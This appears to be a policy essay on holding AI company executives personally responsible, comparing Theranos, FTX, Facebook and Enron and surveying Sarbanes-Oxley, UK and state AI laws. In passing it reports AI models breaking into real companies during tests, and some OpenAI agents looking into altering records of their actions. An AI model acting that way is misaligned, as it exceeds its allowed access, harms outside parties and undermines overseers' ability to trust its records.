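| Shares on a public exchange | No | No | Yes | Anthropic, Meta and the parents of xAI and Google DeepMind |
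| Founder controlled most votes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Meta and probably xAI's parent |
| Outsiders could check the main claims | Test accuracy, but not which machines it used | No | No | Abilities of released models, but few safety claims |
| A jury found fraud | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Private ownership matters less for AI than it did for Theranos, because most of the AI companies or their parents are now publicly listed. Listed companies must publish audited accounts, which would have made FTX's missing billions much harder to hide. But financial audits don't cover safety testing, which may be poor even at a company whose accounts are accurate.

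A closer parallel is that outsiders cannot check some of the companies' claims. Anyone willing to pay could have tested Theranos's accuracy. In July 2015, researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York had 60 healthy adults take the same tests at Theranos and two established laboratories, and Theranos returned abnormal results 1.6 times as often. Outsiders can test a released AI model even more easily, so a company could not conceal for long that its chatbot didn't work. Outsiders know much less about models still in development, or about how carefully staff monitor them. Reporters who questioned Holmes were told that the answers were trade secrets, and an AI company can give the same reply about its safety work, sometimes with good reason.

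The lessons of these cases about founder control apply to Meta and probably xAI, but less to OpenAI and Anthropic. Theranos's board shows that eminent directors are of little use when they lack votes and expertise in the product. OpenAI's safety committee at least has the expertise.

The most important difference is that an AI company's staff may not know that a model is dangerous. Holmes's employees knew that her device failed its quality checks, and Bankman-Fried's closest colleagues knew where the customers' money had gone, so former staff or a leaked document could expose both founders. An insider can expose an AI company in the same way if it lies about its tests or breaks its own rules. But no whistleblower could have corrected Anthropic's first explanation of its models' break-ins, for instance, because its own researchers had not yet found the mistake. For dangers that staff don't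 know about, the useful precedent is the unannounced laboratory inspection, with inspectors who can run their own tests.

Facebook is therefore a better comparison for most disputes about AI than Theranos or FTX, because it had a working product and a powerful founder, and its harms were often legal. In 2018 its founder accepted responsibility for a scandal at a televised hearing attended by nearly half the Senate, but the privacy law passed that year came from California rather than Congress. State legislators have also moved before Congress on AI.

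## When the law holds executives personally responsible

A statute or a regulator's order can create a legal duty by naming the executive who must answer for a risk, specifying the statement he must sign, and punishing him if it is false. These rules single out individuals, as founder-centred coverage does, but they apply equally to obscure and famous executives. Mark Zuckerberg took on no new legal duty when he told senators in 2018 that he was responsible for what happened at Facebook.

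### Why fining the company may not be enough

Companies act only through people, so when an AI company releases a model before finishing its safety tests, somebody made that decision. A court can question that person, bar them from the industry or send them to prison. When a court fines the company instead, the shareholders pay, and most of them knew nothing about the decision.

The fine may also be small compared with the company's revenue. The Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion penalty against Facebook in 2019 was a record for a privacy case, but it equalled about a month of the company's revenue, and Facebook's shares rose on the day the press reported the amount.

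American prosecutors often penalize a company without charging any individuals. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which companies avoided conviction by accepting penalties and promising reforms. Prosecutors also charged individuals in only about a third of these cases, and few of those charged were chief executives.

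Executives with more to lose seem to take fewer risks. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021) studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880. A banker could lose household property if his bank failed, but new laws protected what a wife brought into the marriage if the couple married after the laws changed. Banks run by men who married after the change borrowed more, and they lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. A banker's wedding date has little to do with his skill, so this is unusually good evidence that personal liability matters. But those bankers understood the risks of a bad loan better than anyone yet understands the risks of a new AI model.

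### Sarbanes-Oxley: signing the accounts

Enron, an American energy company that had hidden debts in partnerships it controlled, went bankrupt in December 2001. Jeffrey Skilling, who had resigned as its chief executive that August, told Congress he had believed the company was in good financial health. In July 2002, weeks after the telephone company WorldCom admitted to another huge accounting fraud, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes it harder for executives to claim they did not know the true state of their company's finances.

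The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer each to certify every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have read the report, that as far as they know it contains no important falsehood, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, which are meant to catch errors and fraud. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is wilful. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the Securities and Exchange Commission can also make the two executives repay a year's bonuses, even if someone else committed the misconduct.

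Prosecutors have rarely convicted a chief executive of false certification. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first to stand trial for it. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud at the company, but his lawyers blamed them, and an Alabama jury acquitted him in 2005.

Investors seem to have learnt little from executives' signatures on company accounts. In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered several hundred of the largest companies to certify their past accounts, and Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found that share prices barely moved when they did. A signature could still change what executives do before they sign. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that companies increasingly used accounting assumptions to inflate their reported profits until 2002, and did so less after the Act. More companies then hit their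 profit targets by changing the business, for example by cutting research or advertising, which the certificates did not cover. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors, and the scandals had alarmed boards, so Cohen and colleagues could not separate the effect of the signature from these other changes.

### The UK: a named person for each risk

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on the banking crisis concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and later covered most financial firms, is meant to prevent this. Regulators must approve senior managers before they take up their posts. Firms submit a statement of each manager's responsibilities, and larger firms also keep a map of who is responsible for what.

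If the firm breaks a rule, the regulators can look up whose job it was to prevent it. They can ban that manager or impose an unlimited fine, but they must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison, though no banker is known to have stood trial for it.

The case closest to AI is that of TSB, a bank that locked many customers out of their accounts in 2018 when it moved to a new computer system. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier running the system was ready. Anthropic and Meta both relied on a contractor, Irregular, for the tests in which their models broke out. Under a British-style regime, the regulator would have known before the tests began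 who was responsible for checking Irregular's work. Senator Blunt Rochester had to write to Zuckerberg to ask who at Meta could approve such a test.

There is little strong evidence of the regime's effect on behaviour. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms have reason to please their regulator, and the survey did not compare them with firms outside the regime. The regulators have penalised very few senior managers under the regime, so its effect probably comes mostly from executives knowing and writing down what they are responsible for.

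### The FTC's order to Zuckerberg

Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC included a 20-year order. Zuckerberg and the company's designated compliance officers must each certify every quarter that Facebook's privacy programme meets the order's terms, and every year that the company complies with the whole order. Anyone who signs a false certificate can face civil and criminal penalties. The order also created a privacy committee of independent directors and required an outside assessor to check the programme.

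The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. One dissenter, Rohit Chopra, objected that it gave Facebook's executives "blanket immunity" for earlier conduct and did not change the company's business model. The other, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, would have taken both Facebook and Zuckerberg to court. The majority replied that a lawsuit would have taken years and might have won less.

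The dissenters' objection matters because Zuckerberg signs the company's certificates but was never a defendant in the FTC's case. If Facebook breaks the order, the FTC can pursue Facebook, but it can pursue Zuckerberg over a certificate only by showing that it was false. Shareholders later alleged in a Delaware court that the directors had overpaid the FTC to keep his name out of the case. The directors denied it, and in July 2025 the defendants settled on the trial's second day, before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

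Nobody seems to have measured whether the certificates made Facebook more careful. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken the order, citing many gaps the assessor had found in its privacy programme. The agency proposed tighter limits on Meta but did not accuse Zuckerberg of signing anything false.

The commission went further with a less famous executive, James Cory Rellas, chief executive of the alcohol delivery company Drizly, when it named him in a 2022 case about a data breach. The resulting order requires him to set up a security programme at any future company he runs that collects data on more than 25,000 people. The FTC could seek similar terms if its current inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic finds that they broke consumer protection law.

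### What the AI laws require, and of whom

Neither the three American state laws on advanced AI nor the European Union's AI Act requires a chief executive to certify anything about the company's most capable models. The table sets out what the laws require. In each state, most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

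| Law | Who has the duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Independent audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | The company | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The company | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | None | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
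| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; main duties from 2028) | The company | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models (since August 2025) | The company | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | None, but the European Commission can evaluate models itself | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

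The state fines are small enough to absorb. A company with $500 million in revenue, the minimum for these laws to treat it as large, earns $1 million in less than a day. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. California's legislators also reduced theirs from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The European fine could be much larger. Based on its 2024 revenue of about $164 billion, Meta could owe nearly $5 billion, about as much as it paid the FTC.

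Summaries of these laws are not always reliable. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note from the law firm Skadden, that New York's law applies only to models that cost over $100 million in computing and uses a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no minimum computing cost and sets the threshold at more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, as the other two states do.

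The reporting deadlines apply to fewer incidents than the table suggests. In all three states, a developer must report an incident only if someone was killed or hurt, a catastrophe happened, or a model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. The break-ins of summer 2026 injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Developers probably would not have had to report most of them, even though the models attacked real companies. OpenAI's comes closest to qualifying, because some of its agents looked into altering the records of their actions.

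Two provisions still affect founders. All three states forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they do so in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Suppose Altman told a podcast host that a model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, although he knew tests had found it could. A state attorney general could probably treat his remark as OpenAI's and fine the company, but Altman himself would owe nothing.

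The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires large developers to let staff report dangers anonymously and to share those reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Illinois copied the rule. Such rules make Skilling's defence harder to use, since a chief executive who has received a report can't easily say that nobody told him.

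Illinois comes closest to the British model. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must be financially independent of the developer and must assess its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for safety. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects auditors to look for clear lines of accountability and suggests that companies might appoint a chief AI safety officer. But only the lead auditor has to sign the report, and executives face no penalty if the auditor finds that they fall short.

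New York and Illinois also require companies to name three contacts, whose only duty is to receive the state's enquiries, and to disclose their main owners. A publicly traded company has to name only those who own at least half of it. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes with a much smaller share of its stock, so Meta may not have to name him unless officials count votes as ownership.

Under the voluntary code that accompanies the EU's AI Act, companies should make particular executives responsible for the most serious risks and give the board oversight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. However, the signatories choose the executives themselves, and the Act sets no fines for executives who fail in that role.

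### France summons Musk

French prosecutors have tried to hold an AI founder personally responsible under ordinary criminal law. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the case to January 2025, when the French MP Éric Bothorel complained about changes to X's algorithm and Musk's "personal interventions" in running the platform. The prosecutors later added to the case posts in which Grok questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz, and sexualised images of women and children that it generated in the winter of 2025–26.

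On 3 February 2026, Paris prosecutors searched X's offices in the city and summoned Musk, as the platform's "de facto and de jure" manager, to a voluntary interview on 20 April. They also summoned Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025. X called the allegations baseless, and Musk called the search a "political attack". Neither Musk nor Yaccarino attended, according to Quartz (2026).

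Fortune (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US Justice Department had refused to assist the investigation. The prosecutors had written to American authorities suggesting that somebody might have orchestrated the scandal over Grok's images to raise the value of X and xAI before their stock market listing. They have published no evidence for this, and the scandal seems an unlikely way to attract investors, since it led to investigations in several countries.

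In May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges, who have wider powers. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, by warrant if they did not appear. In France, being under formal investigation means that a judge has found serious or consistent evidence against a suspect. It is not a conviction, and many such cases never reach trial. The suspected offences include complicity in distributing sexual images of minors as an organised group, which carries up to ten years in prison.

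The judges had apparently not taken that step by late August, when Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for it in a forthcoming book. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) introduced her as the Frenchwoman who "dares" to take Musk to court, presenting a case about algorithms and data as a contest between two people. Brousse may also have made it easier for Musk to call the case political by publishing a book about her struggle with a suspect while judges were considering his case.

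So far the summons has done Musk little harm. X restricted Grok's editing of images of real people on 14 January, nearly three weeks before the search, so it was responding to public outcry or regulators, not to his summons. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, could not stay away, because French police arrested him at an airport near Paris in August 2024. Judges placed him under formal investigation within days. The next month Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of suspected criminals in response to valid legal requests, though Durov said that little had changed. Personal liability works best when the authorities can reach the person, so American law matters more than French law for the leaders of American AI companies.

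### Scapegoats, stand-ins and silence

A rule that holds an individual responsible may lead to the wrong person being punished. At TSB the regulators fined the head of technology but not the chief executive, and at HealthSouth the finance chiefs went to prison or accepted other punishments while Scrushy was acquitted of the fraud. AI incidents can have many causes, and Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to find out why its models had misbehaved. The British test of reasonable steps offers some protection, because a manager who checked carefully is not liable for a failure that nobody could have foreseen. It offers less protection when a company gives the responsibility to someone without the power to stop a release. Illinois's auditors should at least notice such an arrangement, since they have to assess whether the responsible staff are empowered.

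Companies can also have a junior employee sign if the law lets them. The EU AI Act requires a signed declaration for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but lets the company choose who signs. Sarbanes-Oxley avoids this problem by requiring the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign. Many of them now ask their subordinates to sign certificates too. These can alert executives to problems, but they can also help a chief executive blame subordinates, and the HealthSouth trial suggests that juries may accept that defence.

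The most serious objection is that executives may learn to disclose less. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) examined companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak internal controls. Only a minority had admitted the weaknesses beforehand, although their executives were signing certificates throughout, and the share admitting them fell over time. With Biyu Wu, they later found that companies that had admitted weaknesses were more likely to face lawsuits and lose their managers after a correction than those that had not.

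Silence about an AI incident could be more dangerous than silence about financial accounts, because other companies may be running the same kind of test. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records after OpenAI's disclosure, and two of the victims had noticed nothing. A chief executive who risked prison for every break-in would have had good reason not to order that search. Personal penalties are therefore safer if they apply to false certificates and missed reports, but not to accidents that executives report promptly.

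The state laws already follow this principle to some extent. They fine companies for failing to publish a document, report an incident or tell the truth, and they keep incident reports out of public records. But they also fine a company that breaks its own safety rules, and an honest incident report might reveal the breach. A developer can lower the risk of a fine by writing vaguer rules, and no executive has to sign them.
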